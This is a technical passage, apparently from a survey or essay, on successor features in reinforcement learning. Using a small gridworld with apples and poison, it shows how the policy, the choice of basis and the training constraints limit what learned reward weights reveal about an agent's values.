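Suppose each object is orange or blue and is a box or a triangle, and the features count each colour and each shape. A reward of 1 for orange boxes and blue triangles and −1 for the other two kinds is not a weighted sum of these counts. If the four kinds are equally common, regression gives every feature a weight of 0. The successor features don't determine the value either, because collecting an orange box and a blue triangle produces the same counts as collecting an orange triangle and a blue box, although the first pair earns 2 and the second −2.

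Reinke and Alameda-Pineda (2021), in *Successor Feature Representations*, get around this by predicting how often each complete feature vector will occur, with later occurrences discounted. They call this prediction ξ and compute values as

Q^π(s, a) = Σ R(φ) ξ^π(s, a, φ)

where the sum runs over all possible feature vectors φ, and R can be any function of them. In the example, the agent predicts orange boxes, orange triangles, blue boxes and blue triangles separately. When the features are discrete, this is the same as ordinary successor features with one indicator for each combination, so the span has grown because there are more base features. But the method can't separate things that have identical features, so it doesn't help with the gridworld's rotten apples.

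The tests used four rooms with objects of this kind, over 300 tasks of 20,000 steps each. Ordinary successor features did about as well as the method when the rewards were close to a weighted sum of the features, but earned less than half as much when the rewards were furthest from one. In a driving environment where the rewards depended on keeping preferred distances from three markers, ordinary successor features did worse than plain Q-learning, which transfers nothing between tasks.

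For continuous features, Reinke and Alameda-Pineda divide each feature's range into bins and treat each feature separately, which works only if the reward is a sum of one function per feature. An unrestricted reward requires a separate bin for every combination of the features' bins. With 11 bins per feature, that means 1,331 combinations for three features and about 26 billion for ten. The method's advantage largely disappeared when the agents had to learn the features.

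A wider span does not make the factorization unique either. Their convergence proof determines ξ only up to adding functions that contribute nothing to the value. Similarly, the two training errors of Chua and colleagues constrain ψ only through its product with w.

Ollivier mentions another way to cover more rewards, auto-regressive features, in which the finer features depend on the coarse weights already computed for the task. For example, a gridworld agent might first fit weights to apple and poison. If apple gets the higher weight, the agent adds a third feature that separates orchard apples from other apples. If poison gets the higher weight, the third feature separates poison eaten at the start from poison eaten in the thicket. Each task still has only three weights, but the agent can now express rewards from two different three-dimensional spans.

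However, the encoding is no longer linear. The sum of a reward from one span and a reward from the other may lie in neither, so adding two tasks' weight vectors need not give the weights of the combined task. The third weight also refers to apples in some tasks and to poison in others, so it is not comparable across all tasks even if each span has a fixed basis. Successor features stored for one version of the third feature cannot be used to evaluate a task that uses the other.

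## How the policy enters the successor features

Widening the span changes Φ, but the successor features Ψ = (I − γP^π)⁻¹Φ also depend on the matrix P^π, which combines the environment's transition probabilities with the agent's policy.

To separate the two, write P^π = PΠ. The matrix P contains the transition probabilities, with one row per state-action pair and one column per state. The matrix Π contains the policy, with one row per state and one column per state-action pair. The series for Ψ becomes

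Ψ = Φ + γPΠΦ + γ²PΠPΠΦ + …

The weights w can come out of the sum because they appear only once, at the end of every term. The policy Π appears between copies of the transition matrix P, so it has to stay inside. The successor features ψ therefore depend on the agent's policy as well as on the world, and reading Q = ψᵀw as knowledge of the world multiplied by values wrongly treats the policy as part of the world.

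### One weight vector and two Q-functions

In the gridworld, the careless policy eats an apple in the thicket only a third of the time, while a careful policy eats only apples there. Both agents have the weights (1, −1).

| State and action | ψ, careless | ψ, careful | Q, careless | Q, careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, go left | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Start, go right | (2, 2) | (4, 0) | 0 | 4 |
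| Orchard, eat apple | (4, 0) | (4, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| Thicket, eat apple | (2, 2) | (4, 0) | 0 | 4 |
| Thicket, eat poison | (1, 3) | (3, 1) | −2 | 2 |

The better first move is left under the careless policy and right under the careful one, although the environment, the features and the weights are the same. For any two policies π and π′, the difference is

Ψ^π′ − Ψ^π = γ(I − γP^π′)⁻¹(P^π′ − P^π)Ψ^π

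The middle factor is zero wherever the policies agree in the next state. The inverse spreads the remaining differences back to every pair from which the agent can reach them. Here the policies differ only in the thicket, so the rows for going left and for the orchard do not change.

The same successor features can also have different causes. Suppose the thicket offered a single action, "eat", and chance decided whether the agent got an apple (one time in three) or poison. Going right would again give ψ = (2, 2). A poison count of 2 could therefore mean that the agent doesn't mind poison or that it can't avoid it.

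Using successor features from the wrong policy can also give the wrong weights. Suppose an observer knows the careful agent's Q-values in the thicket, 4 for an apple and 2 for poison, but has the successor features of the careless policy. Solving 2w₁ + 2w₂ = 4 and w₁ + 3w₂ = 2 gives the weights (2, 0), which fit exactly and make the agent appear indifferent to poison. A Q-value for going left would expose the mistake, because these weights predict 6 and the true value is 2. This mismatch can easily arise during training, when the policy keeps changing. Carvalho and colleagues note that an agent learning both its policy and its successor features has to update the features as the policy changes, and until it does, the stored ψ describes the agent's earlier behavior.

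*Robust Successor Features* tries to take the environment out of ψ as a factor of its own. It assumes that transition probabilities are weighted sums of transition features, with weights p, just as rewards are weighted sums of base features with weights w. Then

Q = pᵀτ(s, a, z, q)w

where τ is a matrix and the vectors z and q specify the reward and the dynamics for which the policy is optimal. If p equals q, the formula gives the exact value. If p differs from q, it is exact only for the first transition, because τ already contains all the later steps under the dynamics q. So the environment ends up both in p and inside τ, and the policy never leaves τ at all.

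### An agent that never meets poison

The careful agent starts in the middle, goes right and eats apples forever. It visits only two state-action pairs. The poison entry of ψ is 0 at both, so the weight on poison has no effect on the agent's values along this path.

| State and action | On the agent's path? | ψ | Q, w = (1, −1) | Q, w = (1, 0) | Q, w = (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, go right | yes | (4, 0) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
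| Thicket, eat apple | yes | (4, 0) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Start, go left | no | (3, 1) | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Thicket, eat poison | no | (3, 1) | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Under the careful policy, the actions an agent takes have the same values whether it hates poison, is indifferent to it or likes it as much as apples. All three agents can also behave the same way, because with a weight of 1 on apples, the careful policy is optimal for every poison weight up to 1, although at exactly 1 it ties with all the others. Only the values of actions the agent never takes differ between the three cases.

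Fitting the reward directly does not help, because the careful agent's data contain no poison and so leave the weight on poison undetermined. Software that returns the minimum-norm solution would give (1, 0). A reader of these weights would conclude that the agent is indifferent to poison, when the data contain no poison because the agent avoided it.

If the agent occasionally eats poison, the poison weight can be estimated, but only imprecisely. Suppose the observed rewards contain random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the agent eats poison on 10 of 10,000 steps. The standard error is then about 0.32 for the poison weight and 0.01 for the apple weight.

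An observer who sees the agent's actions but not its rewards can also learn from its lapses. Eating an apple and eating poison in the thicket both lead back to the thicket, so their Q-values differ by exactly w₁ − w₂. In the model of choice that Filos and colleagues use, an agent with weights (1, −1) would eat poison there 12% of the time, one with (1, 0) would do so 27% of the time, and one with (1, 1) half the time. But this observer learns only the difference between the weights. An agent with weights (2, 0) would behave exactly like one with (1, −1), because the agent eats something on every step and so gets the extra reward of 1 whatever it does.

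Someone with access to the agent's network could instead read its Q-value for going left, which is 3 + w₂ when the apple weight is 1. This works if the network's estimate is accurate for an action the agent no longer takes. An agent that stopped eating poison long ago gets no new data about it, so the estimate depends on old experience or on extrapolation from similar situations.

### An index that doubles as the weights

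An agent that handles many tasks needs successor features for many policies. Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, train one network to cover them all by giving it a description of the policy as an extra input. They describe a policy by a task for which it is optimal, so the policy index z is itself a weight vector. The value of policy z on task w is then

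Q(s, a, w, z) = ψ(s, a, z)ᵀw

An agent that wants to do well on task w usually sets z = w. The same vector then selects the policy and weights the features, which *State2vec* (2019) calls a "double dependency". Forward-backward representations do this too, with F(s, a, z)ᵀz. (This is why a change of basis has to carry the index along with the weights.)

The product looks linear in z, but F changes with z. In the gridworld, the best policy goes right and then eats whichever food has the higher weight. Going right has ψ = (4, 0) if apples have the higher weight and (1, 3) if poison does, so its value when the index and the weights are equal is

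z₁ + 3 max(z₁, z₂)

The value is 4 for z = (1, −1) and 2 for z = (−1, 1). The two vectors add to (0, 0), which has a value of 0 rather than the sum of the values, 6.

The optimal value is the maximum of ψ^π(s, a)ᵀw over all policies π. In a finite environment, this maximum is a piecewise linear function of w, with one policy on each piece. Within a piece, raising a weight by 1 raises the value by the matching entry of that policy's ψ. With a weight of 1 on apples, the value of going right is 4 for every poison weight up to 1, because the agent eats no poison there, as in the avoidance example. Above 1, the value increases by 3 for each unit of poison weight.

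Suppose we change the poison weight from −1 to 2 to find out how much the agent cares about poison. If only w changes, the agent still follows the careful policy and the value of going right stays at 4. If z changes too, the agent eats poison in the thicket and the value is 7, which reflects the change in behaviour as well as the change in reward.

The vector z is also less precise as an index than as weights. The indices (1, −1), (2, 0), (0, −2) and any other vector whose first entry is larger than the second all select the careful policy, but they give different values when used as weights. Zheng and colleagues prove the general version for forward-backward representations. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it does not change which policy is best, so an exact F must give the same output for the indices of the old and new rewards. We therefore can't tell from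 F alone which of these rewards the agent received.

Near a crease, a tiny change in the weights can change ψ completely. With weights (1, 0.99), going right has ψ = (4, 0) and a value of 4. With (1, 1.01), ψ is (1, 3) and the value is 4.03. Borsa and colleagues warn that a good approximation of the successor features for one task in principle gives no information about those for another task, even a similar one. A neural network's output usually varies smoothly with its inputs, so it will tend to blur such jumps. In the gridworld, a blurred ψ of (2.5, 1.5) would still give nearly the right value at the crease, because there an apple and a poisonous berry are worth almost the same. Checking the Q-values would not reveal the error, even though no optimal policy eats that mixture.

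### What the agent follows when it combines policies

An agent using generalized policy improvement usually follows a new policy whose successor features are not among those stored.

Suppose a gridworld agent has stored successor features for the careless policy and for a policy that eats only poison in the thicket. On the task (1, −1), eating an apple in the thicket has a value of 0 under the careless policy and −2 under the poison policy. Eating poison there has values of −2 and −4. The agent therefore eats an apple on every step. For that action, its own ψ is (4, 0), while the stored vectors are (2, 2) and (1, 3). The apple's value under the agent's own policy is therefore 4, rather than the 0 on which it based its choice.

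The guarantee by Barreto and colleagues still holds, but the agent also uses the stored values to choose its first move. These are 2 for going left and 0 for going right, so it goes left. Going right would be better, given how the agent would act in the thicket, but it has no successor features for that behaviour. It would have to evaluate its new policy to learn this, and then improve on that policy to go right.

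Borsa and colleagues let the agent choose which indices to include in the comparison. If it includes only the new task's weights, it relies entirely on the network's generalization. If it includes only the training tasks, it performs ordinary generalized policy improvement. Including both makes the distance term in their bound zero, but the other term is the largest error in ψ over all the included indices, so a poor prediction for the new index can loosen the bound overall.

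A large enough set of stored policies always includes an optimal one. In the gridworld two are enough, but Alegre, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard*, note that the number often grows exponentially with the number of features. They use the option keyboard, in which a higher-level policy chooses a different weight vector in each state and the agent applies generalized policy improvement with those weights. Their algorithm looks for tasks that the agent can't solve this way with its current stored policies, and adds policies until no such tasks remain. They prove that the resulting set allows optimal behavior for every reward in the span and is never larger than a complete set. In a simulated mining task with three features, two or three policies were enough for nearly optimal returns.

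The weights in ψᵀw then serve to steer the agent. In a driving simulation where the task was always to go fast and stay in the right-hand lane, the agent followed one stored policy for ten steps while that lane was occupied, another for the next ten, and then the first one again. Alegre and colleagues also show that the option keyboard can solve some tasks whose rewards lie outside the span of the features, as long as the best policy switches between policies that are optimal for rewards inside it. One such task was to collect every item of one type before any of the other. No weight vector over the agent's features describes that goal, so the vectors that steer the agent towards it can't represent it.

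### Transfer when the best policy changes

Lehnert, Tellex and Littman (2017), in *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, tested how useful one set of successor features is when the goal moves. Their agent walked through a 10 × 10 grid towards a goal cell with a reward of 1. It had one base feature per state-action pair, so every reward was in the span of the features and the agent could represent the true successor features exactly. They compared it with a similar agent that learned only Q-values.

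When the start and goal moved by one cell every 400 episodes, the agent with successor features lost much less performance than the other agent. Keeping its old successor features also worked much better than starting from scratch. In a harder test, the goal moved between the four corners every 100 episodes. The agent with successor features averaged 34.5 steps per episode, compared with 99.5 for the other agent. After each move, both agents returned to acting almost at random and then gradually became greedier.

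In another run, the agent took a random action 30% of the time throughout. It learned the first task but reached the 200-step time limit on the next ones. When a reward like the first came back, it solved the task easily. Lehnert and colleagues attribute the failures to ψ's dependence on the policy, and illustrate it with two small tasks that differ in the reward for two transitions. The best action at the second state is a in one task and b in the other, so the successor features at the first state differ, although the agent takes the same action there in both tasks.

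The example proves that ψ has to change, but the failed run is weaker evidence that the agent failed for that reason. That run also differed from the successful one in its exploration and had a much shorter time limit (200 steps instead of 4,000). An agent that rarely finds the new goal can't learn the new weights either. The agent kept a single ψ and had no library of policies to choose from, so the experiment provides little evidence about generalized policy improvement.

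Lehnert's dissertation, *Encoding Reusable Knowledge in State Representations* (Lehnert, 2021), reports a later version of the test. The goal alternated between two opposite corners or between two diagonally adjacent cells, and the agents explored by starting with overly optimistic values. When the goal moved between corners, successor features carried over from the previous task again sped up learning. They served only as a good starting point, because their error rose sharply each time the goal moved and the agent had to relearn them. When the goal moved between neighbouring cells, the agent that carried over plain Q-values did best, unlike in the 2017 result. How much successor features help thus seems to depend on training details, but in both studies the agent had to relearn them.

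Lehnert instead proposes carrying over a grouping of states that is detailed enough to predict the rewards of any sequence of actions. Such a grouping can still be used when the policy changes because it has to work for every policy.

### Removing the policy from the representation

Other researchers still predict future features or visits, but look for a form of these predictions that does not depend on one policy, so the policy has to enter somewhere else.

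*Successor Feature Sets* (Brantley, Mehri and Gordon, 2021) replaces the single vector ψ with the set of all vectors that some policy can achieve. This set depends only on the environment, the features and γ. From the gridworld's start, it contains exactly the mixtures of apples and poison on the line segment between (4, 0) and (1, 3). The best value for a reward is the largest ψᵀw over the set, which for w = (1, −1) is 4, at the end point (4, 0). The paper also gives an algorithm that finds a policy to match any vector in the set.

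Such a policy may not be unique. For example, going left gives (3, 1), and so does going right and then eating poison a third of the time. The set also doesn't help with the avoidance problem, because the end point (4, 0) is best for all poison weights up to 1.

The method's main drawback is the amount of computation, because the exact set can grow faster than exponentially with the number of steps ahead. Brantley and colleagues therefore store only the set's most extreme points in a limited number of directions. In their tests on a small car-on-a-hill problem and an 18 × 18 grid, this left an error that further computation did not remove. The error was smaller when they stored more points, and larger when they used more features or the agent could see less of the state. The method also needs an accurate model of the environment, and they don't expect their implementation to work in large,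 unknown environments.

*Proto Successor Measure* (Agarwal, Sikchi and colleagues, 2024) uses the fact that the visits of every policy satisfy the same linear equations, in which the flow into each state equals the flow out of it. Every solution is a fixed part plus a weighted sum of basis functions. The fixed part and the basis depend only on the environment, and the policy enters through the weights.

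For the gridworld, let x be the probability of going left at the start, and y the expected discounted number of poisonous berries the agent eats in the thicket. The feature totals from the start are

(4, 0) + x(−1, 1) + y(−1, 1)

where y lies between 0 and 3(1 − x). Always going left means x = 1 and y = 0, which gives (3, 1). Going right and being careless means x = 0 and y = 2, which gives (2, 2). Multiplying by w gives the value, 4 − 2x − 2y for the weights (1, −1). The environment, the agent's behaviour and the reward now each have their own place. Another choice of basis functions would give the same policy different coordinates.

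The agent therefore loses the quick step from a reward to a policy. Instead of running a regression, it has to search for the best coordinates under the constraint that no state-action pair has a negative number of visits, which limits x and y in the gridworld. Large environments have too many of these constraints to check individually, so Agarwal and colleagues train with a penalty for violations. They learn the basis from randomly generated policies, and leave open how many basis functions an environment needs and how the coverage of the data affects the result. In tests with 128 dimensions in four simulated environments, their method had the highest average score in each, 3% to 16% above the next best. These tests used a version with base features, so they do not evaluate the fully general form.

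The one-step method by Zheng and colleagues instead represents only the data collector's policy. Since F_β(s, a) no longer takes z as an input, the product F_β(s, a)ᵀz is linear in z. But this product is the value of taking one action and then following the data collector's policy, which the agent will seldom do.

If the data in the gridworld come from the careless policy, the one-step agent goes left and earns 2. It could earn 4 by going right, because it would eat only apples in the thicket. But its values for going right still include the poison that the careless policy ate. A second round of improvement could correct them, but the method stops after one.

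## Which constraints fix the basis, and how far

For a single policy, the features φ determine the successor features ψ. But φ can still be written in any basis, and if the agent learns φ, its span can vary too. Narrowing these choices requires further constraints on the features or the tasks.

### Several tasks that share their features

Features learned from one task can have almost any span, but each further task adds a function that the span must contain. Take m tasks in the same environment and put their rewards side by side in a matrix R, with one row per state-action pair and one column per task. If the tasks share d linearly independent base features, then

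R = ΦW

where the columns of W are the m weight vectors.

Suppose that d of these vectors are linearly independent. Keep only those d tasks and call the smaller matrices R_d and W_d. Since W_d is square and invertible,

Φ = R_dW_d⁻¹

so the d rewards have the same span as the base features, which is why Barreto, Borsa and colleagues could use rewards as features. Now suppose another agent explains the same rewards with d features Φ′ and weights W′. Then Φ′W′_d = ΦW_d. The right side has rank d, so W′_d must be invertible too, and

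Φ′ = ΦW_d(W′_d)⁻¹

This is the change of basis with Aᵀ = W_d(W′_d)⁻¹. More tasks of the same kind can't narrow the choice of basis further, because a single change of basis preserves the rewards of all tasks.

In the earlier example with 100 state-action pairs and ten features, one Q-function left 810 dimensions of freedom in choosing the span. Each further independent task removes 90 of them, so ten tasks fix the span, and the only freedom left is the 100-dimensional choice of basis within it. A task whose weights are a linear combination of earlier tasks' weights does not reduce the freedom. An agent with 256 features and 20 independent tasks therefore has 236 feature directions that its rewards do not determine.

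Chen, Horwood and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Task Structures for Improved Identifiability in Neural Network Representations*, prove the same result for neural networks that predict several quantities from shared features. If two networks make identical predictions, an invertible matrix turns one network's features into the other's, provided that the features vary in all d directions and d tasks have independent weights in at least one network.

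### Tasks that the agent invents

An agent can also make up its own tasks. *Can a MISL Fly?* (Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues, 2024) introduced contrastive successor features, a method that learns varied behaviours without external reward. The agent draws a random unit vector z, called a skill, and follows a policy that takes z as an input. A network φ turns each observation o into d numbers, and the base features are the change φ(o′) − φ(o) from one step to the next. Training adjusts φ so that the score (φ(o′) − φ(o))ᵀz is higher for the skill the agent is following than for other random skills. The policy uses the same score as its reward, and successor features predict the total, so z is both the weight vector and the policy index.

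Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this method recovers the environment's true state s up to a linear map, φ(o) = As. They make six assumptions:

- The change in the true state, s′ − s, always has length 1. The skills also have length 1, and every vector in d dimensions is a weighted sum of them with weights that add up to 1, which takes at least d + 1 skills.
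- Under skill z, the changes cluster around the direction of z, with a probability density proportional to exp(κzᵀ(s′ − s)) for some constant κ.
- Over all skills together, every direction of change is equally likely.
- Each change belongs to one skill, so an ideal observer could tell from it which skill the agent is following.
- The score is the inner product above, and training reaches the best possible value of its objective.
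- The observation is a continuous function of the state, and no two states look the same.

Read literally, the fourth assumption conflicts with the second, which gives every direction some probability under every skill. Reizinger and colleagues also state a weaker version that is compatible with the second assumption, in which different skills only have to lead to different distributions of states. They support the second and third assumptions with measurements by Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues, but those measurements concern the learned changes φ(o′) − φ(o), and the assumptions concern the true changes s′ − s. A robot's joint angles and speeds are unlikely to change by the same total amount at every step, so the theorem describes such environments only approximately.

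Reizinger and colleagues trained the method on a simulated cheetah, an ant-like robot and a four-legged robot observed through their state variables, and again on the four-legged robot observed through camera images. The agent had as many features as state variables. They fitted the linear map that best predicts the true state from φ(o) and computed R², the share of the variance that the fit explains. In the three environments with state variables, R² was high for both the features and their changes. With images, it was high for the features but only moderate for their changes.

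The results with state variables are weaker evidence than they look, because the network receives the state as input and has skip connections, which pass a layer's input directly to later layers and were added to help recovery. Such a network can keep the state linearly readable without much help from the training objective. The test with images is harder to pass this way, and in that test the changes, which the theorem covers first, were recovered less well.

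In a further test with the ant, the agent had a small, fixed set of skills. It visited fewer states and R² fell, as the first assumption would predict. In another, the agent had fewer features than the ant's 29 state variables. The feature changes no longer linearly encoded the true state, but the agent still did well on new tasks.

The sign flip could occur even with a perfect R², because apple − 2 × poison and poison are linear combinations of the apple and poison counts. The method also cannot distinguish a basis from its rotations. Skills are drawn uniformly from a sphere, so rotating every feature vector and relabelling each skill by the same rotation changes neither the scores nor the distribution of skills.

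### Orthonormal features

A family of tasks with no preferred direction can't fix a basis, so the next constraints apply to the features themselves. Features are orthonormal on the data if E_ρ[φφᵀ] = I. A change of basis turns the left side into AAᵀ, so A may only be a rotation or a reflection. The condition AAᵀ = I consists of d(d + 1)/2 separate equations, which leaves

d² − d(d + 1)/2 = d(d − 1)/2

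free numbers. With 50 features, that is 1,225 instead of 2,500.

With orthonormal features, the regression formula for the weights reduces to w = E_ρ[rφ], so the weight on a feature no longer depends on what the other features are. The weight on poison can therefore no longer change sign while the poison feature stays the same, as it did before. But a rotation can remove the poison feature altogether. If half the steps in the gridworld's data are apples, then √2 × apple and √2 × poison are orthonormal, and the first task has weights of about (0.71, −0.71). Rotating by 45 degrees gives the features apple + poison, which is always 1, and poison − apple, with weights (0, −1). Rotations preserve lengths and angles, so the weight vector still has length 1, and the cosine between two tasks' weights is the same in every orthonormal basis.

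### Eigenfunctions in a fixed order

Laplacian eigenfunctions, the slowly changing features that did well in the comparison by Touati and colleagues, are orthonormal too. *The Laplacian in RL* (2018) describes a neural network objective for learning them that sums the squared differences between each function's values at neighbouring states, over all d functions. The eigenfunctions minimize this sum, but so does any rotation of them.

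Two functions are enough to see why. Let L be the Laplacian matrix, e₁ and e₂ its first two eigenvectors and λ₁ ≤ λ₂ their eigenvalues. Rotate the pair by an angle θ to get u₁ and u₂. Then

u₁ᵀLu₁ = λ₁cos²θ + λ₂sin²θ and u₂ᵀLu₂ = λ₁sin²θ + λ₂cos²θ

The sum is λ₁ + λ₂ for every θ. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Better Laplacian Representation in Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Graph Drawing*, multiply the terms by decreasing coefficients. With 2 for the first and 1 for the second, the total becomes

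2λ₁ + λ₂ + (λ₂ − λ₁)sin²θ

If λ₂ is larger than λ₁, this is smallest only when θ is zero or a half turn, and a half turn only changes both signs. If the two eigenvalues are equal, the last term is zero and every θ gives the same value.

Repeated eigenvalues are common in symmetric environments. On the ring of twelve states, the sine and the cosine share an eigenvalue, so the index for state 3 can still be (0, 1) in one run and (−1, 0) in another. The gridworld also has a repeated eigenvalue, because under the careless policy every function that takes one value on the orchard side and another on the thicket side is an eigenfunction of P^π with eigenvalue 1.

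Wang and colleagues trained networks to learn ten eigenfunctions in two grid and two continuous environments and measured the absolute cosine similarity between each learned function and the true one. The original objective averaged between 0.22 and 0.31 in all six settings. Wang and colleagues' objective averaged at least 0.96 in five settings and 0.78 in the sixth, a continuous maze. Each average covers only three runs, but the gap is very large.

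Gomez, Bowling and Machado (2023) point out in *Proper Laplacian Representation Learning* that gradient descent can still settle on a rotated solution when the coefficients decrease, because training penalizes features that are not orthonormal but does not rule them out. The best penalty strength varied between environments, and finding it required comparing the result with the true eigenvectors, which would not be available in a real application. Gomez and colleagues instead make each function adjust only to the ones before it, so that the first settles as if it were alone, then the second, and so on. They prove that the ordered eigenvectors are then the only stable solution if no eigenvalue repeats. Over 60 seeds, their method came close to the true eigenvectors in 11 of 12 grid environments. The exception was GridRoomSym-4. If the name means that its rooms are symmetric, repeated eigenvalues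 would be a likely cause.

The online agent in *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* recomputes its eigenvectors every 1,000 steps but keeps its weights. Because the sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, the agent has to match the sign of each new eigenvector to the old one. Otherwise, a weight learned for a feature could be applied to its negative.

### Sparse tasks and independent factors

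The number of nonzero weights a task has depends on the basis, so another way to choose a basis is to minimize that number across tasks. If many tasks reward a single kind of food, they have fewer nonzero weights in total with the features apple and poison than with the features apple − 2 × poison and poison.

Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2022), in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, turn this into a theorem about prediction tasks, in which the quantity to predict plays the part of the reward. A learner searches for features and weights that predict every task perfectly, with no more features per task than the true weights use. The learned features then equal the true ones except for their order and scale, where a negative scale flips the sign. The theorem assumes infinitely many tasks and, besides some conditions that already determine the features up to an invertible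 matrix, two conditions on the weights:

- Among tasks that use the same set of features, the weights vary so freely that no fixed combination of them is zero in more than a negligible share of the tasks.
- For each feature, there are tasks that leave it out and that together use all the others.

The gridworld's two tasks, with weights (1, −1) and (1, 2), violate both. Each task uses both foods, so neither weight vector is sparse in the original basis. If the features are the two rewards themselves, the weights become (1, 0) and (0, 1), so a search for the sparsest weights would choose that basis. To recover apple and poison, the designer would have to add some tasks that reward only apples and others that reward only poison.

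An exact search for the sparsest weights takes too much computation, so Lachapelle and colleagues penalize the absolute size of the weights instead. They also normalize the features, because otherwise a learner could lower the penalty by enlarging the features and shrinking the weights. They tested the method on images of simple three-dimensional shapes, where each task's target was a weighted sum of a few known factors plus noise. At a suitable penalty strength, it recovered the factors well in every setting. But someone who doesn't know the true factors can't find that strength from prediction errors on new data, because a mixed basis can predict as well as the right one. They would have to guess or use a rule of thumb.

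Independent component analysis assumes instead that the true features are statistically independent and that at most one is Gaussian. It also leaves only order and scale undetermined. Two or more Gaussian features are ruled out because independent Gaussian features with equal variances stay independent under any rotation. In the experiments by Lachapelle and colleagues, this method performed much worse when the factors were strongly correlated, while the sparsity method still performed well. Independent component analysis would fail in the gridworld, where the agent eats exactly one thing per step, so eating an apple rules out eating poison.

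Chen and colleagues object that earlier sparsity methods needed more than 100,000 tasks in experiments. They assume that each task divides the factors into causes and effects of the target, and that this division changes from task to task. This assumption also fixes the factors up to order and scale, but with far fewer tasks. In reinforcement learning, it would require some features to be consequences of the reward, such as a score counter on a screen, so it covers only a special case.

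If a person specifies the features by hand and they are linearly independent on the data, no freedom remains in the decomposition. The table lists the constraints from weakest to strongest for N state-action pairs and 50 features.

| Constraint | What stays free | Free numbers, d = 50 | What two runs can compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task, learned features | the span and any invertible matrix | 2,500 + 49 × (N − 50) | reward readouts |
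| d tasks with independent weight vectors | any invertible matrix | 2,500 | spans |
| Contrastive successor features, under the six assumptions | a linear map | up to 2,500 | spans |
| Orthonormal features, known span | rotations and reflections | 1,225 | lengths of weight vectors and angles between them |
| Sparse tasks, or independent non-Gaussian features | order and scale | 50 | which features a task uses, after matching them |
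| Ordered eigenfunctions, no repeated eigenvalue | signs | 0 | sizes of single weights |
| Hand-specified, linearly independent features | nothing | 0 | all weights |

### A unique basis can still be arbitrary

A convention alone can make the weights unique without making them informative. For example, if the first feature is always the agent's own reward, the weights are (1, 0, …, 0) in every run, which is as uninformative as the single weight of 1 when φ = r.

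Uniqueness is still useful. If two runs learn the same rewards, but the agent's weight on poison is negative with one random seed and positive with another, then neither sign describes what the agent values. Saved weights also need a stable basis, as the agent with the changing eigenvectors shows.

Eigenfunctions are a less arbitrary basis than one fixed by convention, because they come from the environment's dynamics. But they also depend on a reference policy, which someone has to choose. *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* builds two bases from the same recorded transitions. The first uses only whether each transition occurred and gives the eigenfunctions of a random walk. The second uses how often each occurred and gives approximately those of the agent's average behaviour. Each basis is unique up to sign if no eigenvalue repeats, but the two differ whenever the agent explores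 unevenly, so the weights for the same reward would differ too.

Whether an agent uses a particular basis depends on how it uses its features. Wang and colleagues use each eigenfunction eᵢ as a separate reward, eᵢ(s) − eᵢ(s′), and the agent learns a separate behaviour for each. Rotating the eigenfunctions would change these rewards and the behaviours learned from them, so this agent depends on its basis. Wang and colleagues found that the ordered eigenfunctions led to better exploration than the rotated ones. In a second application, they reward the agent for getting closer to a goal, measured by the distance between whole feature vectors, which rotation doesn't change.

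Successor-feature agents that act on ψᵀw are more like the second case. Training can still favour a basis, for instance through a penalty on the separate weights, but then the basis partly reflects the penalty. If the conditions for sparse tasks hold, the basis that the theorem picks out shows which aspects of the reward vary separately from task to task. This is a fact about the tasks, and an agent trained without the penalty may learn them equally well with mixed features. Converting its features to the sparse basis afterwards would not show that the agent ever computed with the sparse features.

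### Comparing several training runs

Anyone with access to the features can check how much freedom the training left by training the agent with several random seeds and comparing the runs. They compute every run's features on the same state-action pairs, using many more pairs than there are features. For two runs, they find the matrix A that minimizes the average of ‖φ₂ − Aφ₁‖² on half of the pairs and compute R² on the other half, then repeat this in the opposite direction. Reizinger and colleagues used the same regression, but with the true state instead of a second run.

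If R² is close to 1 in both directions, the two runs have nearly the same span on these data, and w₂ should be close to A⁻ᵀw₁. If R² is high in only one direction, one span contains most of the other. If it is low in both, the entries of the two weight vectors correspond to different features, and only the readouts φᵀw are comparable.

Feature spans should be compared before weights, as three versions of the gridworld agent show. The first has the features apple and poison, with the weights (1, −1). The second has the features apple − 2 × poison and poison, with the weights (1, 1). The third has features induced from a Q-function, (2, 1) for an apple in the orchard and (−2, −3) for one in the thicket, with the weights (1, −1). All three predict the same rewards. Predicting the second agent's features from the first agent's gives an R² of 1, and the fitted matrix turns (1, −1) into (1, 1),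 so their weights differ only because their bases do. Predicting the third agent's features from the first agent's gives R² values of only 0.31 and 0.66 over the five state-action pairs, so their matching weights are a coincidence.

An average R² can be high even when a rarely active feature, such as one for broken vases, is missing. Making both sets of features orthonormal before the fit gives every direction equal weight. The smallest singular value of A then measures how well the worst-matched direction is matched, from 0 for no match to 1 for a perfect one.

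The matrix A also shows which row of the table applies. If, after that scaling, each row and column of A has a single entry near 1 or −1 and zeros elsewhere, the runs differ only in the order and signs of their features. If this happens when none of the constraints was in force, the runs probably share some other bias, such as one from the network's architecture. Training a different architecture on the same data would test that.

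## What the weights can and cannot say about an agent's values

Suppose that several training runs agree on the features apple and poison and on the weights (1, −1). Someone who concludes that the agent dislikes poison could mean four different things:

- The weights describe the reward the agent trained on.
- The agent uses the weights when it acts.
- The weights predict what the agent will do on new tasks.
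- The weights are what the agent values.

The claim about the training reward is the easiest to support. It holds for the readout φᵀw on the kinds of steps in the data, as long as the residual there is small. It does not hold for single entries of w, because a change of basis can flip the sign of the weight on poison. It also does not hold for steps missing from the data, such as breaking a vase if the data collector was careful never to break one. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* points out that if the agent learns its features, one of them may copy the reward. In that case, w contains no information about the reward.

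Even weights that describe the training reward perfectly are weak evidence about the agent, because it can learn them by regression before it learns where its actions lead. If its successor features are still random numbers, its weights can be exactly (1, −1) while it walks into the thicket and eats poison.

### Agents that use their weights

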